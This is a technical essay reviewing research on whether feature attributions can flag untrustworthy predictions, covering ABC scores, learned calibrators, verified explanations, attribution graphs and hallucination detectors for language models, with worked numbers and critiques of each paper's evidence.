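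The theorem fails differently for a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the ratio is 0.5, while the true sensitivity is zero. Jha and colleagues consider the nonzero ratio an advantage, which is reasonable for their purpose because ABC resets a feature all the way to the baseline, and the slope at the input is a poor guide to the effect of such a large change.

But in that case, dividing by the feature's value seems hard to justify. Let $F = 10x_1 + x_2$, with the input at (0.1, 1). Both attributions are 1, and resetting either feature lowers the output by 1. Dividing them by the feature values gives 10 and 1, so ABC picks the first feature ten times as often only because its value is small. In a picture, this would favour dark pixels over bright ones that matter just as much. Choosing features in proportion to the attribution itself seems to fit better with what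 the program then does to them.

### What the experiments measured

Jha and colleagues tested ABC on a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. ABC gave 70% of the MNIST digits a score above 0.85. The researchers also tested out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the network was trained on. These inputs should score low, because the network can only answer with a digit. Only 19% of the clothing pictures in FashionMNIST and 26% of the letter pictures in notMNIST scored above 0.85.

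With a cut-off of 0.85, a system would reject 30% of the digits and still classify nearly one in five pictures of clothing as digits. That is much better than using no score, but the percentages describe only one cut-off. They are compatible with any AUROC from about 0.57 to about 0.94 for separating digits from clothing, depending on how the scores are spread on either side of 0.85. Plain softmax confidence does well on similar tasks. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) includes a table of earlier results that lists an AUROC of 91.0 out of 100 for separating MNIST digits from various other inputs. The networks and unfamiliar inputs differed, so we can't tell from these figures which score is better.

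The scores also fell along with the network's accuracy when the researchers rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees. This shows that harder groups of pictures get lower scores on the whole. But a user with one rotated digit needs to know whether the score separates digits the network misclassifies from those it classifies correctly at the same angle.

Most of the other tests used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network mislabel them. Jha and colleagues used four well-known techniques to make small changes across whole photographs, and also pasted conspicuous patches of a banana, a toaster or a baseball onto 1,000 photographs. Most of the patched photographs got low scores. A patch is an ideal case for the method because the wrong label depends on a small area with high attributions, and removing part of that area restores the right label.

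They also compared three attribution methods. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks, separated digits from other pictures slightly better than integrated gradients, which did better than plain gradients. Testing randomly chosen features as well would have shown how much of the separation comes from disturbing the input, whichever features are chosen.

NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published three reviews of it under the same title. One reviewer asked for the AUROC of the score at identifying misclassified examples, or for the gain in accuracy when the network abstains on its least confident predictions, but the final paper contains neither. The same reviewer wanted a comparison with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to the network's raw scores on held-back examples and includes temperature scaling as a special case.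 The researchers added one, but Platt scaling also seemed to give lower confidence to unfamiliar inputs, and the reviewer could not see that ABC did better. The reviewer also did not think that needing held-back examples was much of an obstacle, since developers nearly always keep some for other purposes. The reviewer suggested testing whether the two scores combined beat Platt scaling alone. This seems to me the right test, and it is the one that later work comes closest to running.

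The all-zero baseline was another worry. A black pixel gets zero attribution under a black baseline, and resetting it to black changes nothing. The ratio is then zero divided by zero, so a program has to treat black pixels as a special case. MNIST digits are white on black, so ABC can erase parts of a digit but never add to it, and it can't be used to test whether one more stroke would turn a 3 into an 8.

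Another reviewer doubted that integrated gradients are concentrated on a few pixels in ImageNet photographs, and warned that an attacker who knew about the score could design an input that gets both the wrong label and a high score. Jha and colleagues answer in the paper that it is harder to attack a network and its confidence score together than to attack the network alone. That is plausible, but they don't say how much harder. The reviewers still liked the idea of rating a prediction by how easily it changes, and recommended accepting the paper.

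### Fragile answers and wrong answers

An ABC score of 0.4 means that 40% of the altered copies kept their label, not that the prediction has a 40% chance of being right. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, describe the score as representing the probability that the prediction is correct, but that would have to be established by comparing scores with accuracy, as with any other confidence score. Elsewhere they recommend choosing a cut-off for the particular model, then measuring what share of all inputs score above it and are classified wrongly, and what share score above it and are classified correctly. This only requires the score to rank predictions well, so its scale doesn't matter.

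*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses nearly the same quantity for a more modest purpose, to measure how robust an explanation is. Its "stability rate" is the share of perturbations up to a given size that leave the prediction unchanged.

ABC measures how fragile a prediction is, and a prediction can be fragile for good reasons. Suppose a retina has one small lesion and the network correctly grades it as mildly diseased. If the program erases the lesion, the network should change its grade to "healthy", as a specialist would. Yet every copy without the lesion lowers the prediction's score. A retina with dozens of lesions would score higher, but only because it has more evidence to erase.

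ABC can also give a high score to a wrong prediction, because it gives high scores to stable predictions, and a shortcut that occurs in many places in the input makes predictions stable. The wolf classifier relied on snow, which filled the background, so darkening a few pixels would leave plenty of it. The classifier could therefore label a husky standing in snow "wolf" with a high score. The same applies to a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts by their headers, if any of several header words is enough for it to label a post as atheist.

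A fragility score could still work on average. If mistakes usually depend on a few features and correct answers on many, ranking predictions by fragility will catch mistakes despite the exceptions. Jha and colleagues report that wrong decisions on adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs often depend on a small, concentrated set of features. Their experiments don't settle whether the same is true of ordinary mistakes on ordinary inputs, which is what a specialist examining an ordinary retina needs to know.

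### Learning which attributions go with mistakes

A second model can learn to tell right predictions from wrong ones using the attributions of predictions whose correctness is known, so nobody has to decide in advance what a suspicious attribution looks like. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) applies this method to a network that answers questions by picking words out of a passage. Ye and Durrett call the second model a calibrator, although it predicts whether an answer is correct and they evaluate it mainly on how well it does so.

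The network was trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and scored an F1 of 92.2 on other questions of the same kind. (F1 measures how much the words in the network's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.) Ye and Durrett then tested it on three collections it hadn't been trained on. SQuAD-Adv consists of SQuAD questions whose passages end with an added, misleading sentence that resembles an answer. TriviaQA has trivia questions with snippets of web pages, and many HotpotQA questions require several steps of reasoning. The network's F1 fell to between 62 and 68 on these collections.

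For each question, they computed attributions with LIME. A list of attributions for 163 particular words would be useless to the calibrator, because the next question has different words. So they sorted the words into 25 types, such as proper nouns and verbs, and by whether they were in the question, the passage or the answer. They then added up the attributions for each of these segments, and for each type of word within a segment, such as all proper nouns in the question. This produced 78 numbers for every prediction, however long the passage.

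The calibrator also received 78 corresponding numbers that described the words without their attributions, along with the network's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. It was a random forest that combined the votes of several hundred decision trees. Ye and Durrett trained it on 500 questions from the new collection for which they knew whether the network was right, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

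They evaluated the confidence score by selective prediction. If we rank the questions by confidence, we can let the network answer only the top quarter, the top half, or any other fraction, and compute its average F1 on the questions it answers. The area under the curve of F1 against the fraction answered, on a scale up to 100, measures how well the confidence score puts good answers first. The area can reach 100 only if all the answers are perfect. A random ranking would give an area about equal to the network's F1 on the whole collection, which is a useful baseline.

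| Collection | Random order | Maximum probability | Calibrator without attributions | Calibrator with LIME attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 68.0 | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 66.3 | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of attributions, since the two calibrators differ only in whether they receive them. Attributions add about 6.5 points on SQuAD-Adv, 1.1 on TriviaQA and 1.6 on HotpotQA, all well outside the variation between random splits. Attributions from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, gave slightly smaller gains on all three datasets. Comparing only the second and last columns would make the gain from attributions on SQuAD-Adv look about twice as large as it is.

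Attributions help most where the network's own probability is least informative. On SQuAD-Adv, ranking questions by maximum probability is hardly better than ordering them at random. The network's F1 on the most trusted quarter of the questions is 72.4 with maximum probability, 82.9 with a confidence score that doesn't use attributions, and 92.3 with one that does, which is about as good as its F1 on the original SQuAD questions. On TriviaQA, the corresponding figures are 82.1, 84.2 and 85.4, and a user might well not notice the difference.

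On SQuAD-Adv, the most important feature was the attribution to proper nouns in the question. The misleading sentences typically contain the wrong names, so an answer that depends on the names in the question is less likely to come from a misleading sentence. Mudrakarta and colleagues had similarly found that misleading sentences failed to mislead the network more often when they lacked a word that was important to its prediction. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the most important feature was the network's top probability, followed by attributions.

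This calibrator uses the content of an attribution, whereas ABC uses something closer to its shape. It measures how often answers with similar attributions were correct on questions from the same source, so it doesn't have to assume that sensible features lead to correct answers. I find this the most convincing use of attributions for judging single predictions so far, mainly because it includes a proper control. Its success doesn't prove that the attributions are faithful, because it doesn't require them to be.

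### Where the learned calibrator stops working

A calibrator learns which attributions go with mistakes in one setting, and the pattern may not hold in another. Ye and Durrett trained calibrators on one dataset and tested them on another. A calibrator trained on SQuAD-Adv scored 72.9 on TriviaQA and 71.4 on HotpotQA. Calibrators trained on TriviaQA and HotpotQA scored 69.3 and 68.8 on SQuAD-Adv. All four scores were worse than those of maximum probability, and the two on SQuAD-Adv were close to random order. The rule about names is useful against one particular trick and can be misleading when that trick is absent.

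Transfer worked better between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the two more natural collections. A calibrator trained on TriviaQA scored 77.0 on HotpotQA, and one trained on HotpotQA scored 77.9 on TriviaQA, both more than a point above maximum probability. But a simpler calibrator that used only probabilities and lengths scored 76.7 on HotpotQA and 77.0 on TriviaQA, so most of the gain on HotpotQA did not depend on attributions.

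Ye and Durrett got better results when they mixed ordinary SQuAD questions into the training and test data. A calibrator trained on SQuAD and TriviaQA scored 90.9 on a mixture of SQuAD and SQuAD-Adv, compared with 85.3 without attributions. Half of the questions in that test were unaltered, and the network usually answers those correctly. A calibrator can therefore do well by recognising which passages contain a misleading sentence, and the attributions evidently help it do so.

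They also tried two tasks in which the network compared two sentences and chose between two labels. On one of them, QNLI, the original network was right about half the time, no better than guessing. With only two labels, knowing that an answer is wrong also means knowing the right one, so the calibrator was in effect solving the task from scratch. It correctly judged whether an answer was right 75.0% of the time with attributions and 74.0% without them, but these results are weak evidence about when to trust a working model.

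The method requires considerable computation. LIME ran the network 2,048 times for each question and about 512 times for each pair of sentences. Ye and Durrett acknowledge this and suggest that the method suits people who pay for access to a model but not for each query.

People who can change the model have a better option in some cases. When Ye and Durrett used the same 500 SQuAD-Adv questions to train the question-answering network further, its maximum probability alone reached an area of 92.7, compared with 83.9 for the calibrator. Much of that difference came from better answers, since the network's F1 on the whole collection rose from 68.0 to 84.3. Further training also did better on HotpotQA (82.5 against 78.2) but slightly worse on TriviaQA (77.6 against 78.7). It is probably the better first choice for someone with 500 labelled examples and access to the network's weights. The calibrator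 is for people who can only send inputs and receive outputs, and it needed only 100 labelled examples to beat the original network's maximum probability on all three collections.

### Attributions as a training signal

Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, use attributions earlier, while the network is still learning. They reason that a network with good grounds for a label should give some words high attributions, and that a network without good grounds should not be confident. During training, they compare examples that the network gets wrong with examples that it gets right. Each example has a strength $t$, the overall size of its attributions multiplied by the network's confidence. For every pair in which the wrong example has the greater strength, training adds the penalty

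$$\left(t_{\text{wrong}} - t_{\text{right}}\right)^2$$

If an example the network gets wrong has a strength of 0.7 and one it gets right has a strength of 0.4, the penalty would be 0.09. Swapping the strengths would reduce the penalty to zero. After training, the network reports its softmax confidence, and no attributions are needed.

The penalty usually improved calibration. It reduced the expected calibration error of BERT, a widely used language model, from 2.54 to 1.11 percentage points on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Temperature scaling alone reduced the error to 1.14, and the two together reduced it to 0.64. But on the task of recognising duplicate questions, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, had a higher error after temperature scaling with the penalty (1.16) than with ordinary training (0.88), contrary to the abstract's claim of improvement in all settings.

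Calibration is the wrong measure for the specialist's purposes. The most impressive result is for BERT on HellaSWAG, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, where the calibration error after temperature scaling fell from 12.83 to 2.11 points. BERT's accuracy there was about 35%, so a constant confidence of 35% would also have been well calibrated. It is also hard to tell how much the attributions contributed, because the penalty includes confidence as a factor, so training could reduce it just by lowering confidence on the examples the model gets wrong.

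### The size of an explanation

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns an explanation into a score by counting its pixels. Each explanation is a set of pixels with a mathematical guarantee that, if they stay fixed, no change to the others within a set limit can alter the label. Starting with the pixels that seem least important, the method lets as many vary as it can, using software that proves whether the label could change. The pixels that must stay fixed form the explanation. Unlike an attribution, the explanation doesn't rank its pixels by importance, but a large one means that small changes in many places could alter the prediction.

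For a small network that classifies MNIST digits, correct predictions needed 177 pixels on average and wrong ones 399, out of 784. This large difference concerns actual mistakes, unlike the published ABC results. But on maliciously altered digits, even correct predictions needed 466 pixels on average, more than mistakes on ordinary digits. A second network, trained to resist such alterations, needed only 311 for its mistakes on ordinary digits. A cut-off chosen for one network or kind of input would therefore be wrong for another.

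Wu and colleagues compared how well explanation size and maximum softmax probability separated 500 correct predictions from 500 wrong ones. They describe explanation size as "competitive" on both digits and traffic signs. A simple classifier trained on both measures correctly judged whether held-out predictions were right or wrong 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs. They don't report results for a classifier trained on probability alone, which would have shown what explanation size added.

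Half of those predictions were wrong, whereas the network is wrong only about 6% of the time. Out of 1,000 ordinary predictions, about 938 are correct and 62 are wrong. If the classifier is right 82% of the time on both kinds, it would send about 220 predictions to a person, including 51 mistakes, and accept the other 780, including 11 mistakes. The error rate among accepted predictions would fall from 6.2% to 1.4%, which may justify having a person check more than a fifth of the cases.

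Explanation size did better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. When a digit network was given greyscale images, the AUROC of explanation size was 0.93 for photographs and 0.98 for traffic signs, both higher than for softmax probability. The proofs are slow, however. One explanation took about half a minute on average for the simpler digit network, which has two hidden layers of ten units each, and several minutes for slightly larger networks that classify colour pictures, which are still far smaller than networks in practical use.

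### What attributions add to the output probability

Softmax confidence can be the same for a correct prediction and a wrong one. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) gives an example with three labels. A network gives probabilities of 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01 to one input and 0.34, 0.65 and 0.01 to another, and the first label is the true one for both. The first prediction is right and the second is wrong, but both have a confidence of 0.65. Any score that ignores which label has which probability will also be the same for both, so separating them requires something other than the sizes of the probabilities.

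Attributions could help judge whether a prediction can be trusted, because they contain information that softmax confidence lacks. Suppose a label leads its only rival by 2 units of raw score. Softmax confidence depends only on that lead. If the most important feature contributes 1 unit to the lead, removing it leaves the label unchanged, but if it contributes 3, removing it changes the label. Two predictions with the same confidence can therefore differ in how much they depend on a single feature, and in what kind of feature it is. These differences are useful for judging trust only if they are related to mistakes.

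Scores that use other kinds of extra information have often failed to improve on softmax confidence. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared softmax confidence with more elaborate scores, including ensembles of several networks, on six sets of medical images, and none was significantly and consistently better at finding mistakes. One of these scores came from ConfidNet, a second network that learns to predict mistakes without using attributions. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, which presents ConfidNet, reports that it beat its rivals in every setting tested, so a score can evidently do well in its inventors' experiments and lose its advantage elsewhere. ABC and explanation size have not yet shown an advantage over softmax confidence at finding ordinary mistakes, even in their inventors' experiments.

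More recent work still trains a second model. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes two such models for a system that looks for attacks in computer network traffic. Both receive the original input. One also receives the system's class probabilities and confidence, and the other receives Shapley values. The system uses decision trees, for which software can compute Shapley values quickly, so computing time is much less of a problem than it is for LIME on long passages. Comparing the two models would show which kind of information is more useful when added to the input alone. Measuring what attributions add to the rest of the information requires comparing a model that receives all of it with one that receives everything except the attributions.

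Ye and Durrett made that comparison, and repeating it for other tasks would do much to settle the question. For the retina network, researchers would take a few thousand graded photographs, some from the original clinics and some from new ones. They would train one calibrator on all the output probabilities and simple image properties such as brightness and sharpness, and another on the same information plus attributions. They would then compare the two calibrators' AUROC for detecting wrong grades, and their error rates among accepted grades when the system passes a fixed share of cases to a specialist. The calibrators should not be trained on photographs from the new clinics, because the question-answering calibrators sometimes transferred badly.

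A third calibrator should get the same amount of computing but no attributions. To compute one attribution, LIME runs the network on thousands of altered copies of the input, so the share of copies that keep the original label can be calculated without running the network again. If that share improved the ranking as much as the attributions did, the useful information would be how stable the prediction is, not which features it is attributed to.

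## The case for tracing a language model's internal features

A retina network produces a single grade, but the language models behind chatbots write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text as input. A 50-token answer is therefore 50 predictions, each dependent on the ones before it.

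A language model's answer can sound equally fluent whether its content came from a document, came from training or was made up. Researchers call invented or unsupported statements hallucinations. Some researchers hope to recognise a hallucination by tracing the computation that produced it, but they first have to decide what the trace should explain.

### One answer, several questions

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The model had already written "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely, so these words deserve credit for the prediction of "noir". But an explanation of where the meaning of "noir" came from should point to "black".

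Integrated gradients can answer either question. For the first, we move both the prompt (the text the user supplied) and the earlier output from the baseline to their real values. For the second, we keep the earlier output at its real values and move only the prompt. The earlier output still affects the prediction, but it gets no credit. Nguyen argues that an attribution for generated text has no fixed meaning until we specify which output it explains, which number measures that output, how the model generates text, what stays fixed, and which parts may receive credit.

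These choices have large effects. Nguyen asked a small language model, OLMoE-1B-7B, 120 factual questions and attributed each token of its short answers. Ignoring signs, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the credit, the question 25%, the system prompt (standing instructions) 10%, and formatting markers 36%. Holding the earlier output fixed changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the first, and the two top-five lists shared just over half of their tokens. Attributing the logarithm of a token's probability instead of its raw score also changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.57.

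A user can easily draw the wrong conclusion from such a map. Suppose a model summarises a report and includes a fact that isn't in it. The attribution for the invented word highlights the preceding words of the summary, so the user concludes that the report had nothing to do with the mistake. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The map shows what made the word likely at that point, and a second attribution that holds the summary so far fixed might still highlight a passage in the report that led to the mistake.

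Completeness, the guarantee that integrated gradients add up to the change in output, can also fail in practice. OLMoE contains many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The selection can change abruptly along the line from the baseline to the input, causing jumps in the output that gradients don't capture. With 200 steps along this line, the sum of the attributions differed from the true change by a median of 47%. Keeping the selection fixed reduced the median error to 17%. The attributions can still be useful when their sum is wrong, since they ranked tokens better than chance for most predictions.

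### Following influence through the model's own text

When a model reasons step by step, much of the prompt's influence on the final answer passes through the steps, and an attribution that holds the earlier output fixed misses this indirect influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents a method called CAGE that includes it. For each piece of generated text, CAGE computes an ordinary attribution that gives credit to both the prompt and the earlier generated pieces. It sets negative credits to zero and scales the rest to sum to 1. It then multiplies the credits along each route from the answer back to the prompt and adds the products.

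Suppose a prompt has two sentences, A and B, and the model writes one reasoning step and an answer. The step gets 0.8 of its credit from A and 0.2 from B. The answer gets 0.1 directly from A, 0.3 directly from B and 0.6 from the step. If we count only direct credit, B matters three times as much as A. But A also contributes $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ through the step, while B contributes $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. The totals are 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B, so A matters more overall.

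Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four models of 3 to 8 billion weights. They deleted prompt sentences in order of their credit and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. It fell faster with CAGE's order than with direct credit alone in all 80 main comparisons, by an average of 11% in one set and 16% in the other. They also gave the models arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences inserted, and counted a relevant sentence as covered if its credit was within 50% of an equal share. With one method, CAGE raised coverage on Llama 3 8B from 0.26 to 0.44. However, this measure rewards attributions for being plausible, since the model may not have relied equally on every sentence it should have used.

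Setting negative credits to zero keeps the totals stable but discards information a user might want. For example, an instruction not to use commas makes commas less likely, so its credit in an attribution for a comma should be negative. CAGE would give it zero credit, as if it had no influence.

### Checking an answer against its sources

Many systems search a collection of documents and give the model the most relevant passages along with the question. A user of such a system wants to know whether the answer is based on those passages. Attributions are better suited to this narrower question than to whether the answer is true.

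*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies LIME's idea to sources by removing sentences from the passages given to the model and measuring how the probability of the original answer changes. Most sentences get no credit, so the user can read the few that do and check whether they support the answer. If they don't, or if removing the passages hardly changes that probability, the user has reason to check the claim elsewhere. The claim may still be true, because the model may have learned it correctly in training. If two passages state the same fact, removing either one alone changes little, so each looks less important than it is.

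Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, automate the check. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the copyright tag in the horse pictures, to find which text in the retrieved passages or earlier in the answer contributed most to each part of the answer. To reduce noise, they count only words that carry meaning, such as nouns, verbs and names. A small language model then classifies each part as hallucinated or not, given that part and its main sources. If the share of suspect parts exceeds a chosen limit, the program flags the whole answer.

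Hu and colleagues observed that hallucinated parts tend to draw more on the model's own earlier output, and less on the passages, than well-supported parts do. This pattern is useful on average but wouldn't be a safe rule by itself. In the example with sentences A and B, 60% of the answer's credit goes to the reasoning step, yet all of it ultimately comes from the prompt. The small model can do better than such a rule because it takes the sources' text as input. Hu and colleagues report better overall performance than earlier detectors on two collections of answers, RAGTruth and Dolly-15k.

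Part of an answer can also be based on the right sentence but misstate its meaning. If a passage says a drug is unsafe in pregnancy and the answer says it is safe, the attribution may well point to that sentence. This helps the user find the mistake, but only if she reads the sentence rather than taking the citation as proof.

### How an attribution graph is built

A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which its layers update one after another. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it for many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once:

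$$r \approx \sum_i s_i w_i$$

Here $r$ is the list of numbers, $w_i$ is a fixed direction belonging to feature $i$, and $s_i$ is how strongly the feature is active. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used an autoencoder with 131,072 features for Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. About 30 of those features are active at a time. People work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts in which it is most active. One feature might be active on mentions of a particular city and another on questions that need a number.

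Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described how to connect such features in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They use transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate what part of a layer does to its input. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of one computation with features as nodes and their estimated effects on each other and on the output as edges. Building one takes several steps:

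1. Run the model on a prompt and record which features are active for each token. These features become nodes, along with the input tokens and the output. Extra nodes stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
2. Hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The effect of one feature on the next is then its strength multiplied by a fixed connection weight.
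3. Draw an edge for each effect. A feature with a strength of 3 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the next feature. If another feature contributes −1, the two together contribute 0.5.
4. Remove the weak edges and any node that no longer leads to the output.

For step 4, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes each pair of layers separately and keeps the largest edges, ignoring signs, until these account for 85% of the total. If the edges have sizes 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 10 and the first three make up 9, so the last two are dropped. A person can read the resulting diagram, but it may omit many small effects that matter together.

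Each step also limits what the graph can show. The graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another, because step 2 takes that as given. The extra nodes have no interpretation, so a graph in which they account for much of the effect explains little. The features belong to the transcoders, which only approximate the model. Researchers therefore test a graph by changing a feature inside the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

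### A familiar name and an invented fact

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) uses attribution graphs to study what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but responded that it didn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name.

The graphs suggested that the model declines to answer by default. Features that promote a refusal are active whenever someone asks it a question. A familiar name activates features that the researchers labelled "known answer", which suppress the refusal. An unfamiliar name doesn't activate them, so the model declines. The researchers tested this by turning on the "known answer" features in a question about Michael Batkin, and the model then claimed that he played chess.

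The same mechanism can produce a mistake without anyone interfering. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model apparently couldn't recall one of his papers, so it named a plausible one from his field.

This is a much better explanation than a heatmap, which would presumably have highlighted "Karpathy" and "paper", the words a correct answer should depend on. The graph shows that recognising a name is separate in the model from having a fact about the person, and that recognition can allow an answer even when the fact is missing.

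The explanation is still hard to turn into a rule for judging single answers. The features that suppressed the refusal for Karpathy also suppress it for Michael Jordan, where the model answers correctly. A user who rejected every answer with active "known answer" features would reject nearly everything the model knows. She would have to look for evidence that the model recalled the particular fact. A missing path in the graph is weak evidence that it didn't, because the path may run through parts of the model's computation that the features don't reproduce.

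### How often a trace explains a mistake

Researchers tend to publish the cases they managed to explain. Tan and colleagues instead started from 926 mistakes by small Qwen3 models on four widely used tests, which cover following instructions, long tasks with software tools, mathematics and programming. To explain a mistake, they find the first wrong token and a better one that would have corrected the answer. They then attribute the difference between the two tokens' raw scores, which cancels out influences that raise both scores equally.

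In one case, the user asked for a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare without any commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, although "and" would have followed the instruction. In the attribution, the word "commas" in the request didn't count against writing one, as it did in a model with 4 billion weights. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern on all four tests. This pattern is awkward for a person reading a heatmap, who has to notice that something is missing.

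Most of the 926 mistakes never reached this stage:

| Test | Mistakes collected | Share suitable for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 (long tasks with tools) | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 270 | 19.6% |

On three of the tests, the main reason was that no single token would have corrected the answer. The shares add up to about 196 mistakes, so the method could have explained at most about a fifth of the total. For the suitable cases, a heatmap over the input was usually enough, except in mathematics, where many mistakes remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues built a graph. For instance, one model wrote a wrong digit while calculating the twentieth power of 1.0175, and nothing in the words of the problem could account for that. The graphs use one node for each token at each layer instead of sparse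 features, which makes them practical for texts of more than 12,000 tokens but too coarse to follow arithmetic.

An appendix gives more detail on 57 cases from three of the tests, although the shares in the table imply about 145 cases. In 23 of the 57, the heatmap offered no clue. Whether an attribution explains a mistake also depends on who reads it. Before the two annotators discussed their definitions, they agreed in 71% of the cases for IFEval, 50% for MATH and 47% for EvalPlus, the programming test. Afterwards they agreed in 88% of the EvalPlus cases. Anthropic's researchers, working with sparse features and short prompts, wrote that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

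There is good evidence that these attributions reflect what the mistakes depended on. In 60 randomly chosen cases, masking the tokens with the most credit always stopped the model from producing the wrong token, and masking 1.7 tokens was enough on average. But the method requires a known mistake and its correction, so developers can use it to understand a failure, but a user who doesn't yet know whether an answer is wrong can't apply it.

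### Turning traces into a verdict

Judging a new answer automatically requires knowing how the traces of right and wrong answers differ. Tan and colleagues looked for natural groups among the graphs of the 23 cases where the heatmap held no clue. They could sort the graphs by how credit built up over the layers or by where it came from, but the two groupings were unrelated. The alternative is to train a detector on labelled examples, as Ye and Durrett did with LIME attributions.

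*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to detect errors in a language model's reasoning. The researchers fitted transcoders to a Llama model with 8 billion weights and built a graph for each step of its solutions to logic, arithmetic and school mathematics problems. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier on these to recognise wrong steps. The classifier did better than comparison methods based on the model's output probabilities or internal states. In some cases the researchers could correct a faulty step by changing a single feature, which suggests that the graphs had captured part of the cause. The signs of error differed between kinds of problem, so a detector trained on one kind transferred poorly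 to another.

HalluSAE, the detector that Chen and colleagues built, uses attributions to decide what to measure. The first stage finds the layers in which wrong answers drift away from the average of correct ones, which in Gemma-2-9B are layers 23 to 35 of 42. The second calculates how much each sparse feature in those layers favours the wrong token over the correct one:

$$c_i = s_i \, w_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

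The vectors $u$ convert the model's final state into the raw scores of the two tokens. Suppose a feature has a strength of 2, and each unit of strength raises the wrong token's score by 0.5 and lowers the correct token's by 0.2. Its contribution is then $2 \times (0.5 + 0.2) = 1.4$. Chen and colleagues keep the 100 features with the largest average contributions and train a logistic regression on those features' strengths. The regression turns a weighted sum of the strengths into a probability.

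The second stage requires the correct token, which nobody knows for a new answer, so in use the detector relies only on the strengths of the 100 features. Choosing these features by attribution helped. On familiar questions they gave an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for 100 random features from the same layers. Some of the chosen features are also easy to interpret. For example, one was most active when the model gave the year 1993 instead of the correct year.

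Chen and colleagues trained the detector on 1,440 answers from the HaluEval collection and tested it on 360 others, then on 4,000 answers to TriviaQA questions. The table compares its AUROC with that of some of the eight other methods they tried.

| Method | What it uses | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Entropy | Uncertainty in the token probabilities | 0.549 | 0.709 |
| Semantic Entropy | Differences in meaning between repeated answers | 0.628 | 0.719 |
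| SAPLMA | A trained classifier on the model's internal state | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| HaloScope | A trained classifier on the internal states of several layers | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| HalluSAE | 100 sparse features | 0.929 | 0.804 |

The advantage over HaloScope shrinks from 8.5 points on the familiar collection to 1.5 on the new one. The results come from a single model, and the paper gives two accuracies, 82.8% and 85.6%, for what seems to be the same detector on HaluEval.

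Half of the answers were wrong, as in Wu and colleagues' test, which is far more than a reliable model would give. On TriviaQA the detector caught 75.6% of the wrong answers and passed about 77% of the right ones. At those rates, if a model gave 1,000 answers and 100 were wrong, the detector would flag about 76 of the wrong answers and 209 of the right ones. Nearly three in four flagged answers would be correct, so a flag alone would be a poor reason to reject an answer. The error rate among the unflagged answers would be about 3.4%, down from 10% overall, so the detector would still be useful if someone could check the 285 flagged answers.

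### Do simpler signals work as well?

*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) includes enough comparisons to help answer this. Its detector, CHARM, represents the language model's computation as a graph in which every token is a node. An edge connects two tokens if one attends strongly enough to the other, and carries the attention scores from all layers. The nodes can also carry the model's activations, the numbers in its internal state. A second neural network passes information along the edges, combines what arrives at each node and predicts whether a token or a whole answer is a hallucination.

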